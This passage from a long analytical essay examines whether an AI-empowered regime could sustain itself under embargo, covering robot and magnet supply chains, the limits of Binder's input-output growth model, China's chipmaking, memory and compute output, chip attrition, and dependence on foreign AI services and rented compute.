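Their estimate fits Binder's, but it is not independent support, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first route.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar think such machines might double in number in days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats. Nobody knows how to build them, so a regime could not count on them to survive a blockade.

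### What robots can do today, and who makes them

Current robots are a long way from running a factory alone. Binder says the newest systems can, for example, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and he accepts that today's AI is not close to AGI. He argues, though, that the hardware is good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance.

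In car plants, robots do most of the welding and painting, where each part arrives in the same position, while people still do most of the final assembly, such as fitting cables, seals and trim. In 2025 humanoid robots from the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a useful job but among the simplest on the line. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault and repairing the machine is much harder, and in a factory without people, machines would have to do it constantly.

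Binder argues that people can fill the gaps left by partial automation. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, the workers whom robots had freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good argument about labour, but it does not extend to imports, because displaced office workers cannot replace imported parts such as gearboxes.

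Many countries also import robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and Chinese firms supplied more than half of those. The United States has few makers of industrial robots and buys most of its robots from Japan and Europe. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla hopes to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000.

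In making robots, the parts matter more than the final assembly. Each joint needs a compact motor, usually with powerful rare-earth magnets, and a precise gearbox. China makes around nine tenths of those magnets, while Japanese companies have long led in gearboxes and now face Chinese competitors. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of some rare earths and magnets, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said this had affected production of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus.

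Analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one of Tesla's Optimus robots would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Binder reckons that a country could easily afford the higher price, because robots make up so little of an automated economy that tripling their price would slow its growth only slightly. But the more expensive robot would still contain parts from several countries, and a closed economy would have to make all of them itself. It would need magnets and gearboxes for its first robots before it had any robots to build the plants that make them.

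The model can't capture this problem, because no country had a humanoid robot industry in 2017. Binder approximates the inputs of a robot factory with a blend of existing industries: 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. In the model, a country with those four industries can build robots even if it doesn't make the magnets they need.

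### Has automation reduced trade so far?

If automation tended to bring production home, we should already see signs of it. Hearing aids are a good test because manufacturers switched almost entirely to 3D printing in the mid-2000s. In 3D printing, a machine builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, and many people expected the technology to let each country print its own goods.

*Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?* (Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2019) compared trade in hearing aids before and after the switch to 3D printing with trade in other goods over the same years. It found that trade in hearing aids rose by roughly 60 percent. Countries that already had an advantage in making hearing aids strengthened it, and developing countries imported more of them. A later version of the study found that exports had doubled or nearly doubled after five years, according to the Institution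 of Mechanical Engineers' report *How 3D printing impacts global trade*. Patterns were similar for 35 other products, including running shoes and aircraft parts.

3D printing made hearing aids cheaper, so people bought more of them, and the firms that were best at printing them sold to everyone else. Hearing aids also cost very little to ship. The researchers' summary, quoted in The Unassuming Economist (2019), suggests that the effect on trade may be different for bulky goods. UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade* adds that the gain in trade could be short-lived if local producers, or even consumers, get easier access to printers.

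The evidence on industrial robots is more mixed. Stapleton and Webb (2021) studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that using robots led firms to import more from lower-income countries and set up more affiliates there. Robots made the firms more productive, so they expanded and needed more inputs. Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers compared countries and industries in *Robots, Tasks and Trade* and also found that more robots led to more imports. But VoxEU's *Why automation in Spanish firms did not cause reshoring* mentions two studies of trade between the United States and Mexico that found the opposite. According to The Robot Report, an OECD study found that robots had slowed the movement of production abroad, but that it was too early to speak of a trend towards bringing it back.

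All these firms were free to import and did so because it was profitable, so their behaviour doesn't show what they could have made at home under a blockade. It does suggest that a country won't become self-sufficient just because its factories automate. A regime that wanted self-sufficiency would have to deliberately pay for plants that made no commercial sense while the borders were open. A group that had only just seized power would inherit whatever its predecessors had bought from abroad.

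### How the calculation treats imports

For most goods, Binder's model requires a closed economy to produce the inputs that are now imported. Treating those imports as free would make the economy look far too productive. American input-output tables do not separate a foreign motor from a domestic one when a factory buys it. They include imports among all the other purchases and offset them with a negative entry elsewhere in the table, according to a guide from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Binder's recipes therefore include imported inputs.

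Dietzenbacher, Albino and Kühtz, in *The Fallacy of Using US-Type Input-Output Tables*, criticise economists who overlook this feature. Using such a table to predict how much extra household spending would raise American output assumes that imports stay fixed and that domestic firms make every extra input, so the prediction overstates the effect on American industry. Dietzenbacher and colleagues call this assumption "heroic", but allow that such a table may suit a case where imports cannot expand, for instance because of quotas.

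A closed economy is an extreme case of that kind, so the tables suit Binder's purpose better than they suit most purposes. He is right to assume that the country must produce its own motors, but it is doubtful that it can, or that it can do so at the same cost as the motors it already makes.

In the one-product economy described earlier, suppose $10 of the $40 of inputs used up each year come from abroad. If the country can make them at the same cost, the economy still doubles in 1.4 years. If making them at home takes three times the resources, the surplus falls from $50 to $30 and the doubling time rises to 2.3 years. If the country can neither make them nor redesign its products to do without them, production stops when the stockpile runs out. Binder's calculation corresponds to the first case. He tests the second for robots and compute by raising their cost tenfold, but the calculation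 doesn't cover the third.

Binder's calculation leaves out imports that have no domestic equivalent. Input-output tables usually list these goods in a separate row, and Binder keeps only the 398 products that have a matching American industry. His model of a closed economy therefore includes neither the production of these goods nor any effect of losing them.

Better American data would be hard to find. BEA publishes estimates of which industries use imported inputs, but it has no direct information about this, so it assumes that every industry imports the same share of a given product. If a fifth of the country's pumps come from abroad, BEA assumes that every industry imports a fifth of the pumps it uses, even if one industry depends entirely on a single foreign model. A regime that wanted to know which factories a blockade would disrupt would have to ask them one by one.

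### One missing product

The model sorts an economy's millions of products into 398 groups. Inputs from different groups cannot replace each other, so a factory that needs steel and electricity cannot make up for a lack of one with more of the other. Products within a group are fully interchangeable, and a dollar's worth of any machine can do the job of a dollar's worth of any other. A country that makes excellent tractors but no machine tools therefore has a machinery industry, and in the model it can expand that industry to make whatever machinery it needs.

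China's ballpoint pen industry depended on imported steel even though any input-output table would have indicated that the country had everything it needed. In the mid-2010s China made around four fifths of the world's pens and more steel than any other country. It still imported about 90 percent of the steel for the tiny sockets that hold the ball, because no Chinese mill could make a suitable grade. Premier Li Keqiang complained about this in public. A state-owned steelmaker succeeded around the start of 2017, after about five years of work.

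China could buy its pen steel from Japan and Europe during those five years. A closed economy would have had to go without it, and would face many such gaps at once. China still imported about $385 billion of chips in 2024, even though, as its officials often point out, it is the only country with every industrial category in the United Nations' classification.

Finer tables might not reveal the problem. Binder found that the American growth rate is higher with 398 industries than with 45, because broad groups average together products that are cheap and expensive to expand. Ossa found that the estimated cost of autarky also rises as the categories get finer. These results are compatible because Binder's data cover only the costs of existing industries, which finer categories describe more precisely, while Ossa measured how unwilling buyers are to give up foreign versions of a product, which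 is closer to what a sanctioned country would experience.

Knowing how to make one product helps mainly with making similar ones. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) draws on research by Hidalgo and colleagues, who mapped products by how often the same countries export them. Countries that diversify tend to succeed with products close to those they already make. A country that makes cars can move into electronics more easily than one that exports only fruit. AI-driven diversification might be limited in the same way.

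AI might help a country learn to make a product faster, because part of what the country lacks is knowledge, and thousands of AI engineers who had read every patent and manual might supply it quickly. The Chinese steelmaker's five years might shrink to one, but probably not to a week, because someone still has to melt trial batches, machine them and test whether the pens write. Much industrial knowledge is also unwritten, and foreign firms guard the most valuable part of it. Binder avoids this difficulty by freezing technology at its 2017 level, which he calls conservative. That assumption is conservative about growth but generous about self-sufficiency, because it lets the closed country use techniques that only foreigners had mastered in 2017.

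The model also assumes that a small economy can run every industry at the same cost per unit as a large one, but a country of five million people can't run a steelworks or chip plant at a hundredth of the usual size without raising that cost. The United States and China have home markets large enough for almost any factory and relatively few gaps in what they can make, though some are critical. Japan has the skills to fill many of its gaps but would need longer. The growth rate of an automated American economy has almost no bearing on what a small state that rents its AI could make for itself.

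### Could chipmaking hold everything else back?

Chips are the most important of the critical gaps. In a comment on Binder's post, one reader suspected that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips every year would be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that a country could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he had not investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector".

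The reader was not convinced, and thought the answer depended on whether enormous spending could quickly expand a very complex industry. Chips might hold back growth at the fourth doubling even if they did not at the first. Another participant suggested separating ordinary chips, whose production should be fairly easy to expand, from the most advanced chips, which need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

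Binder's caveat deserves more weight than he gave it. His figures for buildings and equipment are available for only about 70 broad industries, so he assigns each of the 398 narrower ones its group's average. He therefore counts a chip plant as needing the same equipment per dollar of output as other electronics factories, although it needs far more. Chips' small share of total capital is also a poor measure of the damage from losing them. Baqaee and Farhi showed that an input's share of spending predicts the damage from a small shortage but can badly understate the damage from a large one.

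*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by someone with more than three years' experience of deploying AI in chip plants, is much more pessimistic. It estimates that if humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, they would raise the growth of chip output over the next two or three years from 7 percent a year to between 8.4 and 9.1 percent, and that of advanced chips from 14 percent to about 17 or 18 percent. The writer admits that this is a guess. The forecast also covers only the first few years, which a regime facing sanctions would have to get through, while Binder's growth rate describes an economy that has already rebuilt itself around heavy industry.

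Even Forethought, which takes the possibility of explosive growth seriously, does not expect one country to produce advanced chips alone. Its paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers a future in which AI rapidly improves both its own software and the chips it runs on. This would most likely involve the United States and other countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

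## Could it keep and renew its own computing power?

A leading AI chip depends on companies in at least six places: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea. An AI-empowered regime that lost access to them would keep the chips it already had but would have to make its own replacements as they failed. China is the best test of whether one country can do this, because it is the largest state trying to build the whole supply chain and American export controls have already forced it to start.

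### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia first design the chip, using software to arrange tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its arithmetic. Most of that software comes from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens, which is German. The United States restricted their sales to China in May 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July.

A chip plant starts with wafers, discs of very pure silicon. Machines coat each wafer with resist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, deposit thin films and check for faults. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times over several months. The plant then cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

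Lithography has the fewest suppliers. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print fairly fine patterns. The best of them, immersion machines, put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a much shorter wavelength and prints finer patterns. Because glass absorbs EUV light, the machines use mirrors instead of lenses, and ASML gets those mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. A plant without EUV can print finer patterns with DUV light by exposing the same layer several times and shifting the pattern slightly each time. This method, called multipatterning, takes longer and ruins more chips.

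An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked so that data reach the processor fast enough to keep it busy. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix earned 50 percent of the world's HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and America's Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In the last step, packaging, a plant mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a densely wired base.

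| Step | Leading firms | Main Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Empyrean |
| Wafers and resists | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Several smaller suppliers |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE, Aishengna |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC |
| Making processors | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | SMIC |
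| Making HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

An embargo would affect these steps at different speeds. Design software keeps working once a regime has a copy, although the regime might have to break the licence check. Lithography machines can last for decades but need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers. A plant uses resists and special gases such as helium every day, and resists spoil, often within a year. So a chip plant without a domestic chemicals industry could stop within months, even if all its machines still worked.

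### China's chipmaking machines

Chinese chip plants bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The domestic share was above 40 percent for etching and deposition but 18 percent for lithography, and most of the domestic lithography machines were for older chips or for packaging.

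SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces its best chips on immersion lithography machines imported from ASML. Its densest process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

China has started to build its own immersion machines. State-owned Aishengna planned to deliver about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year. SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong, were to test the first ones on their production lines. As of August, nobody had published how many wafers an hour the machines could process or how accurately they aligned one layer with the next. Speed and alignment accuracy largely determine whether a plant can use a machine for mass production.

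A month before the news, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s, as ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) pointed out. The news made that forecast look too slow, but it may still turn out to be right, because five test machines are far from commercial scale.

The Chinese machines also contain foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the flagship machine uses lenses Zeiss sells only to ASML. A Chinese regime under a full embargo would have to replace those lenses before it could build more machines.

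EUV lithography is further off. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported in December 2025 that scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine. By August 2026 it could produce EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

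Chinese EUV light sources are still much less powerful than ASML's. In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a source that it said used 90 percent Chinese parts. It produced 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines have around 600. With the same mirrors and resist, an exposure at 15 watts would take 40 times as long as one at 600.

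Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years. One of them, the EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho, says he has yet to hear of anyone using an older type of lithography machine, which China announced some years ago, in mass production. These experts have no inside view of China's secret programme, and they come from South Korea, whose chipmakers compete with China's. But ASML itself took nearly two decades to get from its first working prototype to commercial chips, even with the help of suppliers across Europe, Japan and the United States.

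### China's shortage of memory

In 2026 Chinese firms had more trouble getting memory for their AI chips than making the processors. The United States banned sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks before the ban took effect. That stockpile was expected to run out during 2026.

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, has tried to fill the gap. In October 2026 Reuters reported that CXMT would start limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at South Korea's SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in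 volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping its own brand without naming the manufacturer.

Stacking makes high yields difficult because one bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer has a 95 percent chance of success, about two thirds of eight-layer stacks will work, but only just over half of twelve-layer stacks. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that only 35 percent of the memory dies CXMT makes for an older type of eight-layer stack are good, and that 70 percent of the finished stacks work. Together these give an overall yield of about 25 percent, so CXMT needs nearly three times as many wafers as a manufacturer with a 70 percent yield for the same output.

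CXMT also has a commercial reason to make little HBM. Ordinary memory is more profitable and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and use about 30,000 of them for HBM. A ruler who put AI ahead of profit could order the company to use a third of its wafers for HBM, which would roughly quadruple HBM output if CXMT had enough stacking equipment. The country would then have less memory for phones and ordinary computers.

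### How much compute can China produce?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's speed at a standard type of arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, counts as about half an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

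The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates of how many chips Huawei can make from each source of memory in 2026. The last column follows from counting a 950 as half an H100 and assigning the rest of Huawei's total to the older 910C.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or earlier smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
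| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia will probably sell 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s in computing power. Huawei's share is therefore 3.8 percent, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. More than 40 percent of Huawei's computing power depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory.

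Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028. It bases this on forecasts of how many wafers CXMT will use for HBM, allows for failed chips and a five-month production time, and assumes that Huawei gets between 65 and 75 percent of the resulting HBM.

The reason for the gap changes over those two years. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, and its chips get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap is nearly 200-fold. By 2028 the memory advantage falls to 11-fold as CXMT expands, but the advantage per gigabyte grows to 9-fold, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

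The 1 percent figure probably understates what China could make alone, because it leaves out chips with ordinary memory. Adding the 750,000 such chips planned for 2026 raises that year's figure from half a percent to about 2 percent. Ordinary memory delivers data more slowly, which matters most when an AI model is writing its answer and must repeatedly read its stored parameters. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for the earlier stage, when the model processes the user's text.

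The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches similar results from generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make. It puts Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Some financial analysts seem much more optimistic. The broker Bernstein forecast in 2025 that Chinese supply would catch up with domestic demand for AI chips by about 2028. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese firms to meet 86 percent of domestic demand by 2030, in a market worth $67 billion, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*.

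These forecasts are compatible with Epoch AI's because they measure the share of China's demand that its own suppliers meet. Morgan Stanley's figures imply Chinese sales of about $58 billion in 2030. Nvidia's 2026 output would already be worth about $236 billion at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a current Nvidia chip. Chinese suppliers could therefore meet nearly all domestic demand while the country remained far behind. For a regime that only wants to keep its AI running, though, the share of domestic demand matters more.

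### Training AI on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have trained large models on Chinese hardware. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a language model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips, and the Beijing company Zhipu announced an image model trained entirely on Ascend hardware in January 2026. But according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

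Even the successful models offer limited evidence of self-sufficiency. When investigators took apart a 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, they found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had obtained the dies through another company, in breach of American export controls.

Running a finished model is easier than training one. During training, all the chips exchange data constantly, so weak software or a few faulty connections can hold up the whole system. A finished model can run as many separate copies, each on a small group of chips. A regime that had already trained its administrative and policing systems could therefore keep running them on hardware inadequate for training their successors.

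### The United States, Japan and smaller states

The United States would start from a much stronger position. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of AI compute delivered since 2022 at 72 percent, against about 10 percent for China. The United States also has most of the chip design software, many of the best etching and inspection machines, and advanced chip plants owned by Intel and TSMC. But those plants use ASML's machines and Japanese chemicals. When TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

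An embargo on the United States would also hurt the country's suppliers. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so it could not build new machines if an American regime retaliated by halting their export. China has less leverage in advanced chipmaking and would have to rely on its exports of minerals and ordinary goods.

Japan supplies wafers, resists and many of the machines, but no domestic company makes leading AI processors in volume. Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese start-up, is trying to do so with ASML's machines and IBM's technology. A small state that rents its AI usually controls none of these steps and may not own the chips.

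Seizing a foreign chip plant would not necessarily help. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan. Even if the machines still worked, the plant would need its engineers and daily deliveries of chemicals from countries that had just imposed an embargo.

### How long would the existing chips last?

Companies publish little about how quickly AI chips fail. Some of the best evidence comes from Meta, which used 16,384 H100s to train a version of its Llama 3 model. Over 54 days in 2024, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training 220 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of these chips in a year. Some of the faulty chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so the rate of permanent loss was likely lower.

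Experience with older machines suggests that a stock of processors can last for years if someone maintains it. Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 graphics processors, ran for nearly seven years, but its operators had to carry out three rounds of repairs to the processor units, including one on the circuit boards. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, mostly because they expect newer machines to make the old ones uneconomic by then. A regime that cannot buy newer machines has no such reason to retire the old ones.

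Losing a tenth of the stock each year is therefore a reasonable, slightly pessimistic assumption. At that rate, a state has 59 percent of its compute after five years and 35 percent after ten. It could slow the decline by running chips at lower power and taking spare parts from broken servers. Fans, power supplies and optical connections also fail, but most of them are easier to make or smuggle than advanced processors. Losses could speed up later as chips of the same age wear out together.

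The state's share of world compute falls much faster than its stock. If it starts with 10 percent of the total and loses a tenth of its stock each year while the rest of the world triples its own, its share falls to about 1 percent after two years, although its stock has shrunk by only 19 percent.

| Years without imports | State's compute | Rest of the world | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
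| 1 | 9 | 270 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 810 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2,430 | 0.3% |

The state's share falls mainly because the rest of the world is adding computing power so quickly. Even if none of the state's chips ever failed, its share after two years would be only 1.2 percent. Tripling each year is somewhat faster than the recent trend. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the rest of the world's stock grew at that rate, the state would have 1.4 percent after two years.

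The same calculation looks much better for a country that only needs to replace its losses. Suppose China had 5 million H100-equivalents and lost a tenth of them each year. It would need 500,000 new ones a year to keep the total constant, which is about what Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese memory of both kinds. China may therefore already be close to being able to maintain its computing power, as long as SMIC's plants keep working.

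Those plants need foreign servicing as well as foreign machines. A bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, the MATCH Act, would ban servicing of the immersion machines already installed at SMIC, CXMT and other Chinese firms, and would press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese plants have prepared by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market. A complete embargo would leave them with only the parts they had stored or could copy. The machines that make China's chips would then break down first, followed by the chips themselves.

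### Getting more from the same chips

Better software can make up for many years of hardware losses. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model writes) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, at the same response speed for each user. A state that raised its output nearly fivefold in this way could lose a tenth of its remaining chips every year for about fifteen years before its output fell below the starting level.

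A state can make that improvement only once, and a well-run one will have made it before an embargo begins. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from smaller models and shorter training. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If a closed country kept up even a fraction of that pace, its AI could improve while its stock of chips shrank.

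This helps a closed country maintain its computing power far more than it helps it keep pace with rivals. Rivals would use many of the same techniques on far more hardware, so the country's relative position would hardly change. It might even fall behind in software, because researchers need compute to test which ideas work. The country could copy whatever foreigners published, but its own researchers would have to compete for chips with the police and the tax office.

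### Could AI rebuild the chip industry faster?

AI would probably help first with chip design and software, which need no factory. Engineers already use it to lay out chips, and Google has used it on several generations of its own AI processors. AI systems could also improve the software for Huawei's chips, which is much less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of each chip's capacity idle. No embargo could stop this work, and better software would get more computing out of chips already installed.

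Progress in the factory depends on physical tests. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Ten rounds of tests, each building on the last, would take nearly seven years at SMIC's speed and two and a half at TSMC's. AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, simulating some of them and running many at once. Plants can also test a few steps without finishing the chip. But some faults only appear in a complete chip, and even with more computing power, a wafer would still take time to pass through the machines.

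CXMT's history suggests that a chipmaker needs experienced people as well as technical documents. The company says it obtained 2.8 terabytes of technical files that came from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and it licensed many of Qimonda's patents. Wang and colleagues argue that the people it hired mattered more in the long run. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, a former Qimonda executive, could tell CXMT's engineers which of the German designs to keep and how to move a memory cell from the laboratory into mass production. Even with this help and generous state funding, CXMT took nearly ten years to make an annual profit.

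An AI system could read the 2.8 terabytes in a day, but it would have to rediscover much of what Kuesters knew. It might do so faster than people, particularly in a plant where sensors recorded every step. China already has such plants, and thousands of engineers with experience of foreign firms. A state without such plants would have no production data for its AI to learn from.

EUV lithography would be the hardest part to speed up. A regime would need precise mirrors, powerful lasers and stable light sources, as well as the machines that make and measure them. AI might find a good design within months, but workshops could still need years to polish the mirrors. Even the pessimistic forecast in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* assumes that the chip industry can still buy its machines.

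Huawei is trying to do without EUV by stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another. It plans to first use this technique, which it calls LogicFolding, in an AI chip in 2030. China is strong in packaging, and American export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. But the leading bonding machines come from Austria and the Netherlands, and a full embargo would stop those too. Stacking also lowers the share of chips that work. On Epoch AI's figures, a defect density that lets 70 percent of small phone chips work would leave only 12 percent of the largest AI dies intact. If the plant could not test those dies before bonding them, about 1 percent of two-layer stacks would work.

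AI might help most by shortening the rebuilding enough that a useful stock of chips survives it. If a large industrial state took ten years to build a working chip industry behind closed borders, it would have about a third of its original compute left. If AI cut that to five years, nearly three fifths would remain. A small state that had to learn every step from the beginning might take twenty years and have about an eighth left.

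## What if the AI itself comes from abroad?

Most states have neither advanced chip plants nor a company that builds leading AI models. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, counts 193 countries without such a company. When these countries adopt AI, they start relying on a new foreign supplier before they can stop relying on any existing one. A police force that replaces its clerks with an American AI service no longer depends on the clerks' loyalty, but it now depends on an American company and, through it, on the US government.

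Such a state's vulnerability depends on what it holds. The table includes open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

| What the state has | Who can cut it off | How fast | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a foreign AI service | The developer or its home government | Hours | Nothing that relied on the service, unless a replacement is ready |
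| Downloaded open-weight models | Nobody, though developers can stop releasing new ones | Never, for existing copies | The downloaded models, if the state has chips |
| Imported chips on its own soil | Chipmakers and their governments, by stopping sales and support | At once for new chips, over years for installed ones | Installed chips, less perhaps a tenth each year |
| The ability to build its own models | Foreign suppliers of chips and rented computing power | Months to years | Existing models, and slower work on new ones |

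Downloaded models and imported chips give a state real protection only if it has both. A model's files are useless without chips to run them, and a government that rents chips abroad can lose access to them as quickly as it can lose access to a foreign AI service.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

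No foreign government had provoked the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions by letter on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so foreign customers could go back to a slightly older one. A cut-off aimed at one regime would probably cover every American model and last much longer. A ministry that had built its tax or police systems around one would need a substitute already installed and tested.

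Renting also lets the supplier see the regime's work. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A secret police force that used the service to sort its files would leave a month's worth of them with a foreign company, which could also refuse the work.

Leicht expects more restrictions on foreign customers. Developers worry about misuse and about distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. They may also run short of computing power. These problems give them reason to serve trusted American customers first. When Anthropic released an early version of Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, its first list included no firm or government outside the United States.

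### The American rule on rented chips

Some companies, such as Moonshot in Beijing, build their own models but rent the chips to train them. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. The United States requires a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, and in May 2026 it confirmed that this also applies to their subsidiaries abroad, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). It was less clear whether the law covered chips that a Chinese company rented, according to the think-tank brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* from IAPS. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access.

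The department used its existing powers to regulate the supply of chips to data centres, through a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

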